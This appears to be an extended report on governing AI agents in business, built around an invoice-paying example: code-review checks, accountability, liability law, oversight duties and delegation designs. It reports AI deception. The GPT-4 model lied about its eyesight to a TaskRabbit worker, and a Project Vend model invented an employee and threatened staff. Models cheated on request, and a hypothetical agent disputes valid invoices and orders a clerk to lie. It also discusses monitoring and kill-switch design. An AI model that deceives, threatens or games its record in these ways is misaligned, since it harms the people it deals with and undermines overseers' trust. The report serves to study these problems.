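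Asking for more thorough review helps only partly. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed changes to Django, a web framework. They accepted fewer plausible but wrong changes at high effort than at low effort, but the rate of false success stayed between 45% and 78% for every model. The paper recommends that people check its labels, since some changes it counts as wrong may be acceptable.

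Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether it matters who checks whom. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming problems, and then each reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could not run the program and had to submit a final version. The table shows the share of correct solutions and the cost per problem:

| Author | No reviewer | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
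|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4%, $0.23 | 91.4%, $0.39 | 82.8%, $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6%, $0.19 | 89.7%, $0.44 | 84.5%, $0.31 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13 that had been correct. A weaker reviewer from another developer can therefore be worse than none. Claude alone also did at least as well as GPT-5.5 reviewed by Claude, at about half the cost, so a firm should compare the price of a checker with that of a better purchasing agent.

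The 13 spoiled solutions also show a breach of separation of duties. A reviewer that is allowed to rewrite the work becomes its second author, and nobody checks the new version. The invoice department's checking agent should be able to hold a payment and give the reason, but not change the amount or the account. Its mistakes would then cause delays and wasted reviews instead of new wrong payments.

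A check against facts works better than a second opinion. In another of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, the models received the message "verification failed" whenever hidden tests found a fault, and had one chance to repair it. The share of series they completed rose from 51% to 59% on average, although repairs also broke other parts of the programs more often. For the two models tested this way, naming the failed test once helped about as much as three rounds of "verification failed" alone.

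### Choosing checks for the invoice department

**Another developer.** Suppose a checker on the same model misses 10% of faults with a correlation of 0.6, and one from another developer misses 20% with a correlation of 0.3. If two checkers miss shares p and q, both miss

p × q + ρ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

This gives 5.6% for the second checker, against 6.4% for the first. The firm loses 672 dollars a day instead of 768, even though the new checker misses twice as many faults. If it missed 30%, the firm would be better off with the original one. Using the new checker also requires a second contract and gives a second company access to the firm's data.

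The firm should measure the correlation instead of inferring it from the vendors' names. It can put 100 invoices with known faults through both agents. If each agent misses 10 and 6 of those misses are shared, ρ is (0.06 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.56. With so few shared misses, this is only a rough estimate, so the firm should repeat the test. It should also rerun the test whenever either vendor updates its model.

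Giving the checking agent **different information** is probably the better investment for invoices. It can compare each invoice with the warehouse's record of what arrived, which the purchasing agent cannot edit. Recording 200 deliveries a day at a minute each takes more than three hours of staff time. Hiding information from the checker does less. When Song withheld the original request from the reviewing models, scores rose by 2 to 3 points for the two weaker models and not at all for the strongest. Ordinary software that searches for duplicate invoice numbers or changed bank accounts is cheaper still, and shares no training with either agent.

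The checking agent also needs a different objective from the purchasing agent's. If the firm scores it on the known faults it finds, its score doesn't improve when it keeps the queue empty. A checker that looks harder for faults will also hold more correct invoices. Suppose the new instructions halve its miss rate from 10% to 5%, with ρ still at 0.6. The daily loss falls from 768 to about 530 dollars. If the checker now also holds 5% of the 940 correct invoices, the manager has 47 more reviews at 6 dollars each, which cost 282 dollars and take up more than half her day. The change saves money only if the checker holds no more than about 4% of the correct invoices.

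Rotation works against human collusion because it breaks up relationships, but it does nothing if the firm replaces one copy of a model with another. Alternating each month between AI checkers from two developers does help, since the second may catch a mistake that the first always misses. However, the firm has to test and maintain both, and it loses the use of any supplier notes that one checker keeps and the other cannot read.

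Random audits by people can catch faults that both agents miss. Ten audits cost the firm 60 dollars. The auditor should look at the documents before seeing what the agents decided, or she may just agree with them. With a correlation of 0.6, about 4 of the 1,000 invoices still contain an unnoticed fault, so ten random audits a day would find one roughly every five weeks. That is too slow to measure the correlation, and invoices with planted faults suit that purpose better. But random audits can uncover kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

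The finance manager should not run the audits alone, because her bonus may depend on how many invoices the department clears. Larger firms have internal auditors, who check whether the firm's controls work and usually report to the board. They know the business and are cheap to call on, but the firm's executives influence their pay and careers and so, in Tirole's terms, have something to offer them in return for silence.

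Outside auditors depend less on any one manager, but the firm they audit still pays them, and they may want to keep the contract. Since 2002, American law has required the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, and has barred audit firms from keeping the books of the companies they audit. The second rule is another example of separation of duties, and would be a sensible model for vendors that offer to check their own agents.

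An ordinary audit would probably not find the invoice department's problem. Outside auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and 768 dollars a day comes to about 190,000 dollars a year, which a large firm's auditors may consider too small to pursue. The firm would have to commission a separate test of the two agents. If the test took five days of an auditor's time and cost 7,500 dollars, it would pay for itself within a year of 250 working days by reducing the daily loss by 30 dollars. The firm should ask which language model the auditor uses, because an auditor that relies on the same model as the two agents may miss the same faults.

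## Who answers for what an AI agent does

An audit can show that a payment was wrong and how the error slipped through, but the firm still has to settle who answers for it. Suppose the AI purchasing agent pays 5,000 dollars on an invoice that the firm had already settled. The checking agent passes the payment, and the supplier goes bankrupt before the firm can reclaim the money. Four relations to this payment are easy to confuse:

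- **Doing the task.** The purchasing agent sent the money.
- **Being responsible.** The finance manager's job is to see that the department pays invoices correctly. She may leave the work to others, but she has to notice when it goes badly.
- **Being accountable.** Someone must explain the payment to a person entitled to ask, and bear the consequences. The manager answers to the finance director, who answers to the board.
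- **Being liable.** The law makes someone pay. Here the firm bears the loss itself, but if the agent had sent the money to the wrong supplier, the right one could still sue the firm for it.

Many firms use charts that label whoever does the work "responsible". An AI agent can have that label and still hold only the first of the four roles. Of the other three, it comes closest to being responsible, because a firm can give it a standing role and tell it to report problems. But if it stops reporting them, it can't be made to answer for that, and the duty to notice falls back on the person who assigned the role. The agent can't be accountable either. It can write an explanation on request, as the coding agent at PocketOS did, but the explanation is weak evidence of the cause, and the agent loses nothing whatever the consequences.

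Lawmakers could make AI agents themselves liable, since companies are not human beings either, yet can own money and lose lawsuits. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the EU never created the status. When a company pays damages, its owners lose money, so they have a reason to run it carefully. An AI agent with legal status and a small fund of its own would have no such owners, and the firm that deployed it could use it to avoid liability. Compulsory insurance would compensate victims, but a firm can buy insurance without making its software a legal person.

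### What a job title does to the reviewer

People nevertheless assign accountability to AI agents. Wiles and colleagues registered the outcomes in advance and tested this in a randomised experiment about a week after their survey of managers. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. Finance managers received budget documents and human resources managers received job descriptions. According to State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), one budget document contained the claim that a contract would cut costs, while the attached spreadsheet showed them rising.

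Each group read the same documents, and only the stated author differed. One group read that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee in the same position. Of the 1,261 managers in the survey, 857 completed the experiment and 813 also passed an attention check.

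In the full sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appear only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. For that subgroup, the table adds the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label to the average under the "AI tool" label:

| Outcome | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1), from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
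| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Managers who requested further review when a needless request cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability the managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The working paper reports that these managers' error catching fell by 16%, whereas BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice of the team's article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports 18% fewer errors caught. The two figures probably measure different things. The 16% is the fall in the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%, close to the article's figure. The more important discrepancy is that BCG's notice doesn't mention the subgroup, and Rogelberg also reports the effect as if it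 applied to everyone. A July 2026 revision of the paper still finds the effect only in the subgroup, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

The subgroup is small, with roughly 60 managers assigned to each label if its share of the final sample was about the same as in the survey. Wiles and colleagues do not say they preregistered this split, and the shift in accountability is only weakly significant. Firms also choose whether to put AI agents on their charts, so these managers may differ in other ways. Splitting the sample by managers' AI use, industry or firm size did not reproduce the pattern, which makes some alternative explanations less likely.

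Wiles's co-author Kropp describes the additional requests for review as passing the buck. The experiment's scoring supports a more favourable view of the managers. A manager who requested a review gained a reward if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost one if she had caught more. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label made managers' choices fit this rule more often, by about 17 percentage points, so although they reviewed worse, many of them seem to have known it. The invoice department, however, has no second manager to receive the requests.

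Wiles suggests a reason in The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*. Managers feel responsible for their human staff's mistakes and for their own mistakes when using a tool, but an AI employee's mistakes seem to be the responsibility of the technical team or the executives who wanted it. One manager Wiles and colleagues interviewed said nobody would give the AI a poor review or withhold its bonus, and concluded that the technology was at fault.

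### Cheating through a machine

A principal may also like the distance an AI agent gives her. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

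In one study, 597 participants either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Those who delegated either wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls, chose among three sets of example data to train the machine, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
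| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting the dial | about 15% |

A second study with 801 participants, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. To cheat by giving the machine rules, a participant had to write down that a 2 should become a 6. With the dial, she only had to set it to favour profit, and the machine produced the false reports.

Written instructions to language models led to less cheating than the dial. About a quarter of the 390 participants who wrote instructions said they had asked for some dishonesty, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked it of machines more often than of people. The machines complied far more often, though. In the die task, three of the four models carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth carried out 79%. Across this task and another in which participants declared income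 for tax, people carried out only 25% to 40% of such requests, although refusing cost them money. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, complied less often when the researchers added a warning. The most effective warning explicitly banned the particular lie and came at the end of the user's instructions, so a firm would have to write one for every task.

The stakes were tiny, and delegation does not always make people behave worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that it made people behave better in a game in which a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. The problem also predates AI. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who could choose a human delegate to divide money tended to pick the one who would give away least.

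For the invoice department, the results are a reason to hold people to account for the goals they set as well as for their explicit orders. Suppose the finance director tells the purchasing agent to improve cash flow, and the agent begins to dispute valid invoices to postpone payment. The log contains no order to cheat suppliers. The director should still answer for the disputes, because he chose the goal and they were a foreseeable way of reaching it. He might well decide against disputing valid invoices if he had to write that rule himself.

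### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft.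 Elish argues that in both cases public accounts focused on the operators and pilots and neglected the design that had misled them or left them unprepared.

These are selected cases, so they show how the mechanism works but not how common it is. The blame is also sometimes at least partly deserved. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the inattention that automation causes. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

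The finance manager is an obvious candidate for this role if she signs for 1,000 invoices a day and can read only 80. Her signature is on the duplicate payment, and the executive who set the volume appears nowhere in the file. The effect that Wiles and colleagues found can make her position worse. If the firm introduces the agent as a colleague, she may hold it responsible for its errors and check its work less carefully, and the board will then see her as careless.

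### What the deploying firm owes to outsiders

A customer or supplier who suffers a loss usually doesn't have to identify who in the firm was at fault. Under the law of agency, a delegate's acts bind the principal if the principal authorised them, or acted in a way that led the outsider reasonably to believe they were authorised. An employer also answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. These rules are for delegates who are people. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw.

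Air Canada tried a different argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), claiming that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out applications after the journey, and the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

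The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action such as a payment. Moffatt won because the airline itself had been careless, whereas a firm is liable for a clerk's negligence even if the firm was careful. A firm that tested its AI agent thoroughly might therefore escape liability for an error that it would have had to pay for if a clerk had made it. Courts could close this gap by treating an AI agent's errors like an employee's.

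If the purchasing agent emails a supplier that the firm accepts a price of 40,000 dollars, the supplier can probably rely on that email, but it could hardly do so if the price were 400,000 dollars for the same goods. Whether the firm can then recover its loss from the agent's vendor depends mostly on their contract. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, include software, but they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a firm's wrong payments.

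### Legal duties to oversee

Some laws go further and require people to supervise the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

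These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Paying invoices is not on the list, so neither article would cover the purchasing agent. Both would cover an AI system that rated the department's clerks or decided whom to dismiss.

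California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier version in 2025. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision with other information. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, gives managers' evaluations, reviews by colleagues and personnel files as examples. The worker must receive written notice that the employer primarily used AI, a description of the data, and the name of a person who can explain the decision. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, and simply approving what the system proposes will not be enough,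 according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Workers may worry instead that much will depend on what counts as relying "primarily" on a system, which the employer will judge first. A reviewer whose job is to corroborate a dismissal will also tend to look for evidence that supports it, and a personnel file may consist largely of scores from the same software.

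### Do oversight duties make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to supervise algorithms in government. Green cites research showing that people are bad at this, because they defer to wrong advice and often make decisions worse when they overrule an algorithm. He argues that requiring oversight people can't provide does harm, because it reassures the public, makes faulty systems look acceptable, and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to the overseer. His conclusion supports Elish's and adds that the law itself can create the crumple zone.

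One reply is that the evidence comes largely from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where an overseer cannot look up the right answer, whereas she can check an invoice against a delivery note. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) specifies when oversight works. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over her own conduct, and intentions that suit the role. Article 26 partly reflects these conditions by requiring competence and authority.

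Courts can also reject human oversight that is only nominal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Uber pointed to its human reviewers, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

Green would keep people in decisions, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice. The agency would then submit its case to public review. This answers most of the replies, because an organisation would have to prove that it meets their conditions. The invoice firm could hold itself to the same standard. If a test with known errors shows that the manager catches 80% of them when she spends six minutes on an invoice and 10% when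 she spends half a minute, the firm should record the 920 invoices she does not read as unreviewed, and the executive who accepted leaving them unread should sign for them.

Even a competent overseer may lose her motivation. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the more reliable an AI system is, the harder and costlier it becomes to motivate people to oversee it (their research is summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). One reason is that when errors are rarer, an overseer who skips a review is less likely to be penalised. Suppose a manager values the effort of a proper review at 6 dollars, and the firm penalises her only when an invoice she approved turns out to be wrong. If 1% of invoices contain an error, the penalty must exceed 600 dollars to make reviewing worthwhile for her. If the agent improves and only 0.1% contain one, it must exceed 6,000 dollars.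 Accountability alone will therefore motivate her less as the agent improves. If the firm also plants one known error in every 50 invoices, a penalty of under 300 dollars is enough, even at the lower error rate.

### When software directs people

So far the finance manager has supervised the AI agents, but software also supervises people. Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of managers in the United States, 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan said their firm had at least one such tool. The OECD lists unclear accountability among managers' main concerns about these tools.

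Most systems that manage workers are simpler than AI agents, but they already raise the same problem. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported, based on a company letter, that Amazon's system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. About 300 workers at one warehouse in Baltimore lost their jobs over productivity in roughly a year. The supervisors had formal authority, but we would need to know how often they overrode the system to tell whether they had any real authority. Software can also direct people towards conduct that no manager openly ordered. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing software, set to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to relocate, which created artificial shortages and raised prices.

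The evidence on AI agents that hire or instruct people is mostly anecdotal. In a safety test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight, and he solved the puzzle. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, and people restocked the shelves at its request. At one point the model referred to a conversation with an employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find someone else to restock the shelves.

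These models are old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but the position of the person who receives the instruction has changed less. Suppose the purchasing agent tells a clerk to phone a supplier and say that a payment went out yesterday, when it did not. The clerk would be telling the lie, and the agent's instruction would hardly excuse him. The experiments of Köbis and colleagues are encouraging, since most people refused to cheat on request, even when refusing left them worse off. A small study by Cormier and colleagues, *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), is less encouraging. In it, 46% of participants kept renaming computer files until the end because a robot told them to, although many of them argued with it.

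A clerk who can refuse an instruction and reach a person with the power to withdraw it provides a safeguard that a chain of AI agents lacks. To preserve it, the firm should attach a manager's name to every instruction an AI agent gives to staff, and exclude refusals from the figures its software uses to rank staff. California's law would not require either measure, because it covers discipline and dismissal, not the everyday allocation of work.

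### What a named owner must be able to do

Wiles recommends that every AI agent have an owner whom the firm holds responsible for its mistakes. The advice is sensible, but her experiment did not test it, and a name alone can create a new crumple zone. The owner must be able to know what the agent does, change it and stop it. For the finance manager this would mean:

| Ability | What she needs | How the firm can test it |
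|---|---|---|
| Know | The agent's instructions, permissions and error rate, the original documents, and notice of updates | Ask her to explain five recent payments without the agent's help |
| Change | The right to alter instructions and limits, and to cut the number of invoices | Count how many of her changes took effect within a day |
| Stop | A switch that works without the vendor or her superior, and a way to pay urgent bills by hand | Hold an unannounced drill |

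She must also be free to use these powers. A bonus for cleared invoices, for example, would give her a reason to delay stopping the agent. The switch must revoke the agent's access tokens and stop any other agents it has started, or the work may continue after the agent stops. If the agent pays invoices at night, someone else needs access to the switch then.

To match accountability to these powers, the firm should look at how the error arose. If the duplicate invoice was among the 80 that the manager reviewed, and she could see the earlier payment, she should answer for missing it. If it was among the other 920, the executive who set the volume should answer for it. If the vendor changed the model without notice and the new version stopped recognising duplicates, the firm's complaint is against the vendor, and whoever signed a contract that didn't require notice should explain why. Assigning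 each agent a single owner is therefore too coarse, because different people control its volume, permissions and model.

An owner can have too many agents to oversee, as well as too little power. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. No general figure exists, but a firm can estimate its own. If reading an agent's exceptions, checking a sample of its work and correcting its instructions takes half an hour a day per agent, one person working an eight-hour day can own at most 16 agents, if she does nothing else.

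## Four institutional designs compared

A named owner, a payment limit and a checking agent can each work as intended and still leave gaps between them, for example if the owner doesn't know the agent's payment limit. An institutional design settles these matters together. Four recent designs are complete enough to compare. One gives every task its own contract, another copies the way legislatures and courts control expert agencies, a third raises or lowers an AI agent's authority according to the evidence, and the fourth extends the controls that firms already apply to their staff.

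### A contract for each task

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, start from the task. Before handing it over, the principal, who may also be an AI agent, assesses eleven properties:

- how complex and how uncertain the task is
- how long it takes, what it costs and which resources it needs
- how serious a failure would be, and whether anyone can undo it
- how easily someone can verify the result, and how far success is a matter of taste
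- which rules apply, and how much sensitive background the delegate has to see

The central rule is "contract-first decomposition", which means the principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, the principal splits it into smaller parts until an available check can verify each one.

Suppose a supplier bills $40,000 for a $35,000 order. It is hard to verify in one step whether the extra $5,000 is justified, so the department can ask separately whether the warehouse recorded the delivery, whether the quantities match and whether a signed letter allows the increase. A clerk or ordinary software can verify each answer. If no document supports the increase, the finance manager decides whether to pay it anyway to preserve the relationship with the supplier, because no check exists for that decision.

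Tomašev and colleagues prefer to find delegates through markets in which AI agents and people bid for advertised tasks. The principal checks the bidders' certificates and records the agreement in a smart contract, a program that holds the payment until the agreed conditions are met. The contract specifies how often the delegate reports, whether the principal sees the intermediate steps or only the result, and which data stay private. It also protects the delegate, for instance by providing compensation if the principal cancels.

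All this costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that simple, low-risk tasks should bypass it. If arranging and verifying a contract costs 50 cents, the department would spend 500 dollars a day if it used contracts for all 1,000 invoices, but only 30 dollars if it used them just for the 60 doubtful ones.

When a delegate fails a check or stops responding, the system automatically passes the task to another delegate if the firm can undo the failure. If the firm can't undo it and the stakes are high, the system stops the task or calls a person. A misread invoice would go to a second agent, while a payment to an unfamiliar account would wait for the manager.

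Responsibility follows the contracts. Suppose the vendor of the AI purchasing agent sends foreign invoices to another company's translation agent, which misplaces a decimal point and costs the firm 5,000 dollars. The firm claims the money from its vendor, and the vendor claims it from the translation company. If the contract between the vendor and the translation company caps damages at 500 dollars, the vendor bears the other 4,500. Each party also checks the one below it and sends a signed report to the one above, so the firm depends on the vendor's ability to check.

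In a long chain of delegation, nobody at the top can follow what happens at the bottom. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Since an AI agent can't pay damages, the first option works only if the company behind the agent has agreed to accept that liability.

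Nobody has tested the whole design, and parts of it conflict with evidence from earlier sections. Delegates would lose a deposit if they failed, which may deter a vendor but not its software. Where a result is hard to check, several agents could vote on it, with a reward for those in the majority. But Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, so the agents may be rewarded for a shared mistake. Splitting tasks also carries the risk that Shen and colleagues observed in teams of agents, since none of the parts would include the firm's promise to pay small suppliers within 30 days.

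### Rules for an expert agency

Administrative law deals with delegates who know more than their principals. The US Congress creates agencies to regulate specialised fields, and the agencies soon know more about those fields than Congress or the courts do. They may also drift from their purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks what this experience teaches about letting AI systems help govern AI, for example by proposing the level of risk at which a developer must test a model thoroughly. Caputo does not write about firms, but a finance director is in a similar position to Congress when the purchasing agent knows more about the day's invoices.

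When Congress delegates power to an agency, American law requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and to be especially explicit on questions of great significance. The agency must then give reasons, consider all the evidence on record, and let affected people comment before it makes a rule. Courts can check these steps even when they can't judge whether the decision is right. The agency must defend its decision with the reasons it acted on, not a plausible justification it invents later.

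In the invoice department, the director might set the principle that the agent pays what the contract or a signed amendment supports, on the agreed date, and holds the rest. An instruction to protect cash and keep suppliers happy would be too vague, because the agent would have to decide which matters more. The director would also reserve some decisions, such as when the firm pays its small suppliers. Delaying one payment is trivial, but adopting a practice that delays 200 invoices a day is a major decision. The payment system should therefore count how many invoices a new practice affects.

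Under this model, the manager keeps pace with the agent by reviewing rules instead of single cases. Suppose the agent proposes to hold every steel surcharge that doesn't cite the price index in the contract. The rule affects 11 invoices a day, which would take the manager 66 minutes to review. She could instead spend two hours reviewing the rule once. If she circulates the draft rule first, a buyer may point out that one contract uses a different index.

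The duty to give true reasons is hard to enforce, because the reasons a language model states may not be the ones behind its decision. Caputo hopes that methods for examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its reasoning will eventually reveal more about its reasons than courts can learn about those of officials. Reid and colleagues share the doubt but still consider a model's written reasoning one of the best tools available. The firm can also test a reason by removing it. If the agent claims it paid because of clause 7, the firm can run the case again without that clause. If the agent still pays, the clause did not decide the matter.

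Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. A supplier who receives 5,000 dollars too little will complain, but one who receives 5,000 too much may keep quiet. A firm that relied on complaints would mostly learn about underpayments, so it would also need an auditor to look for overpayments.

Administrative law has not settled how much to trust the expert either. For forty years, American courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 because, as Caputo explains, it left agencies too much autonomy. The department faces the same choice if its principle doesn't say whether a scanned letter counts as signed. The agent can decide, which is fast, or the manager can, which lets her control what the principle means. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and admits that administrative law fits many problems of AI governance badly. Decades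 of experience show that the model is workable for human officials, but they care about their careers and dislike losing in court, and an AI agent has neither motive.

### Authority that follows the evidence

In a graduated design, the agent's authority is a quantity that the firm adjusts. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, develops such a policy for investment decisions. The firm has an AI system's proposal and a reference decision from a process that it has validated independently, and it combines them:

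decision = weight × AI proposal + (1 − weight) × reference decision

If the AI purchasing agent proposes paying 40,000 dollars and the purchase order supports 35,000, a weight of 0.6 on the agent's proposal gives a payment of 38,000, and a weight of 0.2 gives 36,000.

The weight depends partly on the firm's beliefs about conditions it can't observe directly. Suppose there are two possible conditions, normal business and a wave of fraud, and yesterday the firm put the probability of a wave at 10%. It knows from experience that a wave follows 5% of normal days and that 80% of wave days lead to another. Before it looks at today's invoices, it should therefore expect a wave with a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 12.5%. The agent then reads the invoices and puts 70% on a wave. For each condition, the updating rule is

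new belief = evidence × expected belief ÷ sum of evidence × expected belief over all conditions

For a wave of fraud, this gives 0.7 × 0.125 ÷ (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.875), or 25%. The agent's alarm raises the firm's belief, but the firm's experience keeps it well below 70%.

Dixon turns the beliefs into a measure of danger called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + shift) × expected loss

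Uncertainty runs from 0, when the firm is sure of the condition, to 1, when all conditions are equally likely. The shift measures how far the belief has moved since the last update. Suppose the loss is 100 dollars on a normal day and 2,000 dollars in a wave. If the belief had been steady until yesterday, Belief-at-Risk was 0.47 × 1 × 290, or about 136. Today it is 0.81 × 1.09 × 575, or about 510. The policy subtracts a penalty proportional to the weight times Belief-at-Risk, so the agent tends to lose authority as the danger rises. The agent's stated confidence makes no difference by itself. A cautious firm can choose a larger penalty.

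Dixon compared the new policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a threshold for the AI system's stated confidence. The comparison used 100 simulated runs for each of four kinds of AI system. The new policy scored highest with unstable, improving and good systems. With a persistently poor system, a rule that moves decisions towards the reference did slightly better. The scores measure the objective that the new policy maximises, which gives it an advantage.

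The simulated investment returns are less favourable. With an excellent AI system, the policy earned 6.1% a year, whereas following the system without restrictions earned 8.9%. With a fragile system, the policy earned 5.6% and following the system without restrictions lost 2.5%, but the reference process alone earned 5.3%. Dixon also replayed historical market data while improving the quality of the AI system's evidence step by step. The average weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the risk-adjusted return (the Sharpe ratio) fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The policy shifts authority as designed, but the evidence that this improves decisions is mixed.

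Blending also works only when the decision is about an amount. The firm can't sensibly send 60% of a payment to a suspicious account, so for yes-or-no decisions it has to define authority by a payment limit or a list of permitted case types.

### Why a good record can mislead

Dixon's updating rule concerns market conditions, not the AI system's own reliability. Reliability enters the policy as a separate input, estimated from past results, but Dixon gives no formula for it. A simple Bayesian estimate, which treats every error rate as equally likely at the start, is

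expected error rate = (errors + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

In 20 working days, the purchasing agent processes 20,000 invoices and makes 20 errors, so its expected error rate is about 0.1%. Suppose that only ten of these invoices listed a new bank account, and the agent handled all ten correctly. Its expected error rate for such invoices is 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%, because ten cases are little evidence of reliability. If a misdirected payment costs 40,000 dollars, the firm's expected loss is about 3,300 dollars per invoice of this type, compared with 42 dollars if it is calculated from the agent's overall record.

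To bring the estimate for new bank accounts down to 0.1%, the agent would need 998 cases without an error. At one case every two days, that would take eight years, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then. The firm should keep a separate record for each type of case, and for rare, expensive cases it should base the limit on the possible loss rather than the record. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, and they suggest separate certificates for separate skills.

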